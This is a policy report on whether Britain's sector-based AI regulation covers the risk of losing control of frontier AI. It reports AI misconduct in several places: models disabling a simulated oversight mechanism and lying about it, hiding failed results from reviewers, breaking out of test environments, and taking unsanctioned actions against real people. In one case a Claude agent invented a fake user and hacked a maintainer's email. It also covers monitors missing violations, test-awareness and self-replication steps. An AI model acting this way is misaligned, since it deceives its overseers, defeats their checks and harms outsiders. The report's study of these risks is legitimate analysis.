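# Whether sector-based regulation is enough for the risk of losing control of frontier AI

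## What the question asks and how to test an answer

Sector-based regulation governs AI through the existing regulators and laws for each area of use, such as finance, health or communications. Britain is the main example. It has no law specific to AI, according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026. British regulators apply existing law, along with some non-statutory principles from a 2023 white paper, wherever someone uses an AI system. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that is not a regulator, tests the most capable models by agreement with the companies that make them.

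Sector-based regulation can deal well with a biased hiring tool and still not cover the risk that people lose control of an advanced AI system, with catastrophic results. Whether it is enough for that risk depends on what losing control would involve, and on which public body, if any, could act early enough to help.

### Frontier AI and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used the term a little more narrowly, for broadly trained, adaptable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. One of its four examples was evading human control through deception. The word "could" matters because nobody can reliably predict which model will turn out to have a dangerous capability,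 so a rule that required proof would take effect only after the model existed. But it also makes the definition vague. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a statute, and suggested starting with models trained with more than some very large amount of computation, a cut-off now known as a compute threshold.

Definitions of loss of control differ slightly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which some 30 governments commissioned, defines it as one or more general-purpose systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a lower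 threshold, which is met when people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study for the British government, includes harm in its definition. Oversight must fail to constrain an autonomous system, and the consequences must be unintended and potentially catastrophic.

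These differences affect which incidents count as loss of control. Suppose a laboratory spends an afternoon unable to reliably shut down one of its models, then succeeds. This is arguably a loss of control under the European wording, but not under the international reports. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a scale, proposed by the research group Apollo Research, that accommodates both readings. The lowest level covers "deviations", which cause harm short of national consequences. The middle level covers severe events that people can still contain, though with difficulty, and the highest covers events that are maximally severe and permanent.

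Here, loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's effective control and that control is hard or impossible to regain. Lesser events count as warnings of it. Loss of control need not end in catastrophe. The 2025 international report notes that computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet. The risk therefore has two parts, losing control and a catastrophe that follows from it, and a sceptic can doubt either.

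According to the 2026 report, three conditions would have to hold together for control to be lost. A system needs the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the system can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing, for example, has more opportunity to copy itself onto new servers than a customer service chatbot does. Capability and propensity take shape largely in training, which the developer controls. Customers partly control opportunity, but a developer that runs its own model on its own computers controls that too.

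### The passive and the active route

On the passive route, people stop exercising real oversight, which can happen without any AI system disobeying them. They hand decisions to AI systems because the systems are quicker or cheaper, and the decisions then become too fast, too complex or too opaque for anyone to check. In other cases, people could check the decisions but don't, because they trust the output. Researchers have documented this "automation bias" in many older automated systems. Competition weakens oversight further, since a company or government that insists on human review may fall behind one that doesn't.

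Loss of control may not happen on any particular day. *Signals in the Noise* describes drift and dependency accumulating as people are gradually displaced from the systems that govern collective life. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes a faster version, in which many agents interacting at machine speed compete for a resource, such as electricity or financial liquidity, and drain it before a human can step in. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people can also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

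On the active route, a system undermines oversight, for example by concealing what it is doing, disabling a monitor, copying itself elsewhere or resisting shutdown. Researchers have observed simple versions of this behaviour in the laboratory. The 2026 international report describes an experiment in which models were given a goal to achieve "at all costs". The models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so.

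Someone might design or instruct a system to behave like this. The more common worry is misalignment, an AI system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developer or user. It can come from rewarding the wrong thing. In one study, people with too little time rated a system's text summaries, and training on their ratings made the summaries more convincing and less true. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

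The misplaced coin example is far from a system that resists shutdown, and the link between them rests more on argument than on observation. Most goals are harder to achieve reliably while an overseer can interfere, so a capable system with almost any wrong goal would have an incentive to escape interference. Some mathematical models support this. But as the 2025 report also notes, key ones wrongly assume that every way of generalising from training is equally likely, so they cannot show how likely the behaviour is in practice.

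Sector regulators are fairly well placed to deal with much of the passive route, because over-reliance happens in hospitals, banks and power grids, where they can insist that a person is able to intervene. British guidance to regulators already calls the ability to interrupt a system "vital", however safe or autonomous the system is. But no sector regulator sees the combined reliance on AI across all sectors, or the delegation inside AI companies. The active route is harder still for them to deal with, because it could begin before any sector has the model.

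### Misuse and ordinary failure

Misuse differs from loss of control because the AI system still obeys a person, but that person wants to do harm. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) accordingly listed the two as separate risks. Misuse can still lead to loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the case in which people deliberately release a highly autonomous system. Somebody could also order a system to resist interference and ignore all later orders, including their own.

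Ordinary product failure is more similar to loss of control, and the 2026 international report covers both in the same chapter. A model may cite a legal precedent that does not exist, give harmful medical advice or write code with a security hole. Such failures have already hurt people, but somebody can usually notice the error, switch the product off, fix it and pay compensation. Most product regulation depends on those steps. They fail in a loss of control by either route, because a remedy that starts with withdrawing the product is little use if nobody can withdraw it.

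### What a rule can attach to

A rule about AI can attach to a use, a model or a company.

Rules on use apply to activities such as lending, diagnosis and broadcasting. This is the British approach, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presents it as a strength because regulators can respond flexibly to how people use AI in real contexts. Rules on models apply to the model itself, whatever it is later used for. A law might, for example, require tests on any model above a compute threshold. Rules on companies apply to the whole organisation and can cover its security, internal reporting and treatment of whistleblowers, including for models it never releases. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised this last kind, "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", though the government had published no such bill by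 January 2026. Real laws mix the types, typically using a threshold to identify the model and placing the duty on whoever trained it.

The choice of regulatory approach determines who is responsible for a failure. In Britain, it is mostly the business that deploys the system. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objected to this in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), arguing that deployers are often less powerful than developers and worse placed to spot or prevent harm. The committee was writing about discrimination, privacy and redress, but its point also applies to loss of control, perhaps more strongly, since a deployer can hardly correct a tendency that arose in training.

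Voluntary commitments also apply to companies, but no one can enforce them. Before its 2023 AI Safety Summit, Britain encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies, and AISI's access to models depends on similar goodwill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in its November report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), describes AISI's work as invaluable. But it says cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. American campaigners made a similar complaint in a September 2026 letter to the Senate, published on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They wrote that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

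### The test

This report uses its own test of adequacy throughout, which no government has adopted. The test draws on three published lists of what regulation of frontier AI would need. Anderljung and colleagues listed standards, visibility for regulators, and ways to secure compliance. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body whose proposals the House of Lords Library summarises, wants powers to define what "safe" means, compulsory testing before deployment, powers to intervene, accountability and reporting duties. The Commons committee found ten gaps in the British framework, including model access, controls on internal deployment, incident reporting and a power to stop.

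Boiled down, the lists yield five questions about any public body that might deal with the risk:

- Does the developer owe a duty that this body can enforce?
- Does the body have a right to the information it needs?
- Can it stop the activity?
- Does it have the expertise to use these powers?
- Does its legal reach extend to a company based abroad?

Each question applies at four stages.

| Stage | What is going on | What adequate powers would permit |
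|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer builds the model and runs early tests | Learning of the training run, setting conditions on it, halting it |
| Internal deployment | Staff use the model inside the company, often before any release | Seeing what access and permissions the model has, and ordering the company to cut them |
| Release | Customers gain access, or the company publishes the model for anyone to copy | Getting test results beforehand, delaying or blocking release |
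| After an incident | A model has acted outside its instructions | Compelling a prompt report, investigating, ordering withdrawal |

A strong answer to one question does not compensate for a weak answer to another. The power to stop an activity is of little use if nobody has to tell the regulator about it, and the right to obtain documents achieves little if no one on the regulator's staff can understand them. Because loss of control is by definition hard to reverse, strong powers after an incident cannot make up for having none before it. Those later powers are still useful, since a report of a small incident may prevent a large one.

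Voluntary arrangements do not count as a yes, even with companies that have cooperated for years. The answer depends on who decides when the company and the public body disagree, and under a voluntary arrangement the company does.

Sector-based regulation passes the test if existing bodies between them can answer yes at every stage, so the test does not require a new regulator or a new law. It leaves out liability and redress, which are on the Commons committee's list, because compensation is possible only if someone survives the loss and someone can pay for it. It also doesn't measure how probable the risk is, so someone who thinks loss of control is a fantasy could accept a fail at every stage and still not be concerned. Passing every stage would not make anyone safe either. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports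 AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. The test assesses expertise separately because a regulator could not simply order a developer to apply a known fix.

Suppose a bank uses a credit model that wrongly turns down sound applicants. The bank needs a financial regulator's permission to operate, so it owes duties that the regulator can enforce. The regulator's staff understand lending, and they can demand the model's records and order the bank to stop using it. It hardly matters if the software came from California, because the bank is within the regulator's jurisdiction and can switch the model off. The bank can then review the rejected applications.

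Now suppose a frontier developer is testing a new model on its own engineering work, months before release, and the model gets around a restriction and starts acting outside its instructions. The model is not yet a product, has no customers and belongs to no sector. AISI has the expertise to understand what happened, if the company chooses to contact it. But the Commons committee lists ten gaps in Britain's powers and rules, including the lack of controls on internal deployment, compulsory incident reporting and a power to make developers stop. Most of the leading developers also have their headquarters in the United States or China. The committee noted similar incidents, in which agents had recently broken out of test environments and got into government systems.

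## What government assessments say about loss of control

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), gave the British government their view of the risk on 29 November 2026 in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which the government published the next day. The directors were "highly uncertain", but they believed that without a change of course AI "could advance faster" than people's ability to supervise it, with "potentially significant consequences for harm".

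This conclusion compares how quickly models improve with how quickly people learn to supervise them. It gives no percentage and is far from a forecast that people will lose control. The directors were firmer about the "significant limitations" of present safeguards, which The Straits Times reported. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a blunter statement that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Because the standard is consistency, a model can do what its developers want nearly all the time and still fit that description.

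### AI systems that speed up AI development

Much of the letter's urgency comes from the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human involvement. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". The fullest summary of their evidence is in ai-monitor's German-language *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026).

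The average OpenAI researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. The agents finish almost half of their multi-hour research tasks without human help. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated from internal company data that models are now improving about twice as fast as before because of this use of AI in research.

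METR's estimate is probably the most important of these figures, because the others mostly measure how much work the agents do. Six days of agent work might produce less than a researcher does in one good day. None of the figures shows recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, since people still supervise the work and choose much of what gets done. But they show the human share shrinking within a year. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has placed in its "High" category for AI self-improvement.

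The directors warned that AI development could accelerate "at the same time as the ability to monitor those systems weakens". Their concern was the combination, since faster research does not by itself cause a loss of control. Monitoring gets harder because agents produce more work than people can read, so companies use other AI systems to check it, and those systems make mistakes too. Each new model also leaves less time to study the one before it.

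About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. According to ai-monitor, an automated monitor flagged about 100,000 logs of agents' activity, and people reviewed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. This may be less alarming than it sounds, because a sensitive monitor raises many false alarms, but 50 logs is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and found no problems, that result would be statistically consistent with real problems in up to about 6% of the flagged logs, or about 6,000.

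AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra raise doubts about the automated checking as well. AISI had the model review records of another model's behaviour that contained known safety violations, and it missed 19% of the violations. When AISI also showed it the other model's written reasoning, it missed 51%. One possible explanation is that the reasoning made the violations look justified. AISI also found the model hiding failed results from reviewers. Newer models increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out their intermediate steps, which leaves a monitor less to read.

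The letter is directly relevant to the internal deployment stage of the adequacy test because developers use their strongest models internally for months before giving outsiders access, and may never release some of them.

AISI does not see everything at that stage. It has its own tests, but the figures on research automation come from the companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make them share models. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the two companies would not give AISI their new models to test. AISI later reported results for GPT-6.2 Astra, but it still depends on the companies' goodwill, which is a reason to expect gaps in the letter that could skew it in either direction.

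### What AISI measured before the letter

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. The institute looked at abilities that a model would need to escape control and concluded that some were improving. It did not try to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in the report.

AISI tested models in controlled settings on simplified steps towards self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers. One such step was obtaining computing power. Success rates rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, but AISI thought that models were unlikely to self-replicate under real conditions, and it had not seen one try without being told to. Models could also sandbag, or deliberately do badly in a test, when instructed to, but AISI had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously.

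The ability to complete long tasks matters too, because a system that loses track after ten minutes could not evade human control for long. In late 2023, models completed under 5% of software tasks that would take a person an hour. Two years later, they completed over 40%.

AISI's cyber tests suggest that the pace has increased since. AISI first found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still. Over a year, doubling every eight months multiplies the length by about 2.8, and doubling every five months multiplies it by about 5.3. The tests are mainly about misuse, but a model that can hack into other people's systems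 has some of the skills it would need to escape from its developer's systems.

The Trends Report gave mixed results on safeguards. AISI's testers found ways around the protections of every system they tried, but on some newer models this took hours instead of minutes. That is real progress against misuse, where a criminal asks a model for help. The protections do much less to stop a model from departing from its instructions on its own.

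The AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered that second problem in its own laboratory seven months later. In 10 of 122 runs of a cyber exercise, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report* of August 2026. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, and none of it amounted to resisting shutdown. The exercise still gave AISI evidence of what agents do unprompted, in addition to its evidence of what they can do.

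### The international reports

The two editions of the International AI Safety Report are research reviews written by independent experts, with advice from government nominees. The first, from January 2025, found broad agreement that the general-purpose systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. Its experts disagreed widely about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. The House of Lords Library quotes the report as saying that some systems had begun to show "rudimentary versions" of abilities to undermine oversight.

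The 2026 edition, published in February, kept the overall judgement that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It expressed more concern than the first edition about the evidence, because models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed before release.

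Both editions treat the severity of losing control as variable. The House of Lords Library says the impact would depend on the powers and objectives of the system involved. It adds that experts disagree about when active loss of control will become a significant risk, and whether it ever will.

The February 2026 report found that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control, while the November letter warned that oversight could fall behind. Much of the difference reflects how AI changed between the two dates. AI led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development when the report came out and 26% by August. The documents also address different questions, since a system can be too weak to escape today while people are becoming less able to supervise its successors.

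### The security service and emergency planning

In his annual threat update in October 2025, Ken McCallum, the director general of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, spoke of future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and ...". He said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios, but he thought it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. He gave no likelihood and described no test, so the speech adds little to the technical evidence. It does show that MI5 had begun to treat loss of control as something it might one day have to deal with, separately from the use of AI by terrorists or hostile states.

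The July 2025 RAND study by Somani and colleagues treats loss of control as a problem for emergency planners. It examines how a government could detect a loss of control, alert the right people and contain the system. Like much emergency planning, it does not estimate how likely such an event is. The study highlights how much a response would depend on cooperation from others. The developer would probably see the first signs, and a government that learned of the problem only from the news would miss the best time to act. The companies that own the computers would have to do much of the containment.

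### An American assessment

The starkest official or semi-official language is in a 2024 report that the US State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI. The report, which predates all the British documents above, examined two dangers from advanced AI, its use as a weapon and loss of control. Gladstone's researchers interviewed more than 200 people, including staff at frontier developers and national security officials. They concluded that in the worst case the most advanced systems could pose "an extinction-level threat to the human species", and recommended emergency safeguards and new legal limits on training.

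The report carried a notice that it did not represent the government's views, so it is better evidence of the questions the department was willing to pay to investigate than of what the department believed. It was based on interviews and analysis, and the people interviewed may have been more worried than their colleagues.

Researchers at frontier developers privately gave Gladstone estimates, ranging from 4% to 20%, of the chance that an AI incident during 2024 would have "global and irreversible effects". Gladstone warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened in 2024, which is weak evidence against the 20% estimate but doesn't refute the 4% one.

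It has since become harder for outsiders to learn the American government's view. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI but decided not to release it publicly (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). Outsiders therefore cannot compare its standards with AISI's or find out whether it covers loss of control.

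### No agreed probability

None of these assessments gives a government's own estimate of the probability of a catastrophic loss of control. AISI's letter, for example, uses the word "could". Individuals have been more willing to give numbers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026).

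Officials have decent reasons for not putting a number on the risk. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because houses burn down every year, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. An estimate would have to rest on a series of judgements about future models, how companies will use them and how well people will respond, and experts disagree about all of these. A single official figure might hide that disagreement. Leaving the figure out does not imply that the risk is low, but it lets readers take "could" to mean 1% or 40%, which would justify quite different laws.

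None of the assessments found that a catastrophic loss of control had already begun, but none found that existing safeguards would hold for much more capable systems either. Those that examined capabilities found them rising. The assessments disagree mostly about how soon this rise will matter, partly because they were written months apart.

### How the language changed between 2023 and 2026

In October 2023, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit, the Government Office for Science wrote that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI that was misaligned or inadequately controlled. It added that many experts considered this very unlikely, with few plausible routes to it. The following month the government founded AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, spoke of making sure that progress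 in a "highly uncertain" field did not catch Britain and the world "off guard".

In early 2025 the government changed the institute's name from Safety to Security, but it did not entirely drop loss of control in favour of crime and cyberattacks. In a letter about the change, *Letter AI Security Institute*, the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, cited the 2025 international report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. He wrote that the government did not yet know the full extent of these risks but must not ignore them.

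By November 2026, the government was describing what companies were already doing. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that the world could be approaching a tipping point when AI development involves "little or no human at all". Burnham argues in the letter for an international agreement.

Politics accounts for some of the change in tone. Burnham was speaking within days of a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which the government thought AI tools had enabled, and he told the committee that November had seen more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined. Those attacks are evidence of misuse and have little bearing on whether an AI system would escape its developer's control, but a reader of the speech could easily confuse the two. AISI's letter is the better guide to what officials had learned, because it contains test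 results. In it, AISI describes itself as "highly uncertain", the same phrase that the founding paper had applied to the field three years before. Officials had gone from not ruling out the danger to believing that it could arise on the current course, but they were no more certain than before.

### What a test of abilities can show

A test of abilities addresses the first of the three conditions for losing control, which is whether a system can undermine control. It provides much less evidence about whether the system would do so or will ever get the opportunity. Even on the first condition, success is more conclusive than failure. A model that completes a task has the ability, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have held back, or the testers may not have found the right instructions or tools.

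In AISI's evaluation, GPT-6.2 Astra suspected that it was being tested in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. Good behaviour in those runs is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Bad behaviour is still informative, because a model that breaks rules when it suspects a test seems unlikely to behave better when it doesn't. The 85% figure would be more informative alongside the share of real tasks in which the model suspects a test. If that share were also 85%, the model would be unable to tell tests from real tasks, so it could not behave well only in tests.

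Tests can also miss rare behaviour. AISI found a problem in its July exercise because it happened in about 8% of runs. If an agent instead did something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, an exercise with 122 runs would have only about a 1% chance of catching it. A company with 30,000 agents, each doing one such task, should expect it to happen three times on average.

Success rates on separate steps also don't translate easily into the chance of an escape. If replicating in the real world takes five independent steps and a model succeeds at each 60% of the time, it completes all five in about 8% of attempts. With 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. But real attempts aren't independent. If one step is beyond the model's ability, all 50 attempts fail, and a cloud provider that is monitoring the account may block it after the second attempt. The same test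 score is therefore compatible with almost no risk or a great deal of it, depending on facts that the test did not measure.

How much harm an AI system would do after escaping is a separate question. No laboratory can test how a society would respond to a system that nobody can shut down, how quickly companies would disconnect their computers, or how much damage the system would do first, so assessors have to reason from analogy and from smaller incidents.

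Better tests would narrow the uncertainty. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, argue that better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI are urgently needed. In October, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published technical guidance on gaps in how developers evaluate models during training (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). AISI says that it cannot publish the full scope of its own methods because the work is sensitive. Withholding methods is reasonable for tests of cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it means that outsiders, including Parliament and the sector regulators, must take part of AISI's evidence on trust.

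## What experts warn and what sceptics answer

Officials have avoided putting a number on the risk, but many people outside government have published estimates, ranging from under 1% to well over 50%. The reasoning behind an estimate is usually more useful to officials than the estimate itself, because they can check some of the steps.

### Christiano, Hinton and Bengio

Paul Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, hosted the lectures. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He later led AI safety work for the US government and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

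In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes Christiano's definition of an AI takeover. AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. A takeover in this sense is a loss of control, but it need not mean extinction.

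He put the chance at about 50% over the three years if development continues as fast as possible. A week later he told an interviewer that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. These figures are compatible. A constant yearly risk of about 21% would give a 50% risk over three years, and he thinks the yearly risk is well over 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down.

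In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano sees perhaps a one-in-three chance, at the current pace, of superintelligence within a year, meaning systems much better than people at almost everything. Developers would get there quickly because AI systems would do much of the research, and he thinks people would quite likely lose the ability to control the systems along the way. A company that noticed this happening might want to slow down, but its security is too weak to stop someone from stealing the model or the methods, so slowing down could give the thief the lead. He also doubts that companies' risk assessment is good enough for them to notice in time.

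Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they fix their security, which could take six to 12 months. He was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view.

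It is harder to check why a superintelligent system would want to take over. Christiano's argument starts with training, which rewards a model for scoring well and not for helping anyone. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an example Christiano uses, an AISI evaluation in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to complete a task. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent lied, invented a second user to vouch for the code and hacked the maintainer's email. This is good evidence that a model can treat people as obstacles, but weaker evidence about takeover, because the agent was still trying to finish its assigned task.

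Hinton argued more generally that being intelligent is different from wanting what people want, and that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. He compared human supervision of superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. The comparison leaves out that people build these systems and can inspect them. Still, Hinton's point is that nobody knows how to use that advantage to control them reliably, and AISI's directors agree that present methods do not make this possible.

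Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has concentrated on a technical alternative. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop what he calls Scientist AI, which would estimate what is true without pursuing goals of its own. It could also check the actions that AI agents propose and block dangerous ones. Even if it works, companies would use it only if they chose to or the law required it.

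Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are at the pessimistic end of the debate. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI will not stop at human level, that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals, and that today's methods will very likely give them the wrong ones. They therefore expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. They also quote Hinton giving a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years on one occasion and a risk of more than 50% on another, which suggests that even experts are unsure of these numbers.

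### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's estimate is much lower. In August 2026 it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low", up from "very low" in its previous assessment, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that rating on several linked claims. The models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. The misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour. If it did miss some, monitoring and restrictions on what models can access would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic lists ways this reasoning could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

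METR reviewed the argument in October, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it asked for no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

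Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

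A rating that depends on limited capabilities no longer holds once those capabilities improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The limits are also getting harder to find. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on its capabilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

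In METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had more access than almost any other outsider, but a government that relies on its reviews still depends on what Anthropic agreed to show METR and make public.

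### What surveys found

Surveys cover more people than a few prominent voices, but the best-known ones are getting old. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. They asked one group how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean about 16%. They asked another group about the same outcome resulting specifically from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Both figures were higher, with a median of 10% and a mean of about 19%.

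The two estimates are inconsistent, because a catastrophe from one cause cannot be likelier than a catastrophe from any cause, but different people answered the two questions. Mentioning a mechanism probably also made the outcome easier to imagine. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

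Forecasters with good track records were less worried than AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which superforecasters, people who had done unusually well on shorter-range questions, debated specialists for months, but this barely narrowed the gap between their estimates. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2% and 12%.

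The superforecasters have since done badly at predicting AI progress. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Their error about mathematics doesn't mean they are wrong about extinction, but if their estimate of that risk was low partly because powerful AI seemed far away, that reason should now count for less.

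### The normal-technology argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most developed sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and to spread slowly, as they did, because organisations take years to change how they work.

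Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations hand over consequential decisions only after an AI system has proved reliable on smaller ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws and tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. They add that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. A system might behave well until it gained power, but they consider deception an engineering problem. In their view, developers can examine a model's internals, and better AI also helps to detect deception.

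Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because they think the real risk may be zero and research could tell us whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was either zero or 100%, and better measurements could settle which. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation would not resolve much of the uncertainty.

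Sector regulation fits this picture well, because if the danger arises where people use AI, the regulators who oversee those uses are well placed to address it. Companies in industries such as steamboats, meatpacking and mining have often competed at the expense of safety, and ordinary regulation dealt with it. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo's cautious approach won out over the laxer ones at Cruise and Uber, partly because regulators could revoke a licence.

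Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity would help against attacks by both criminals and misaligned systems. They oppose restricting who can build powerful AI because the knowledge is already widespread, and because relying on a few companies means one leak or failed safety technique could affect everybody.

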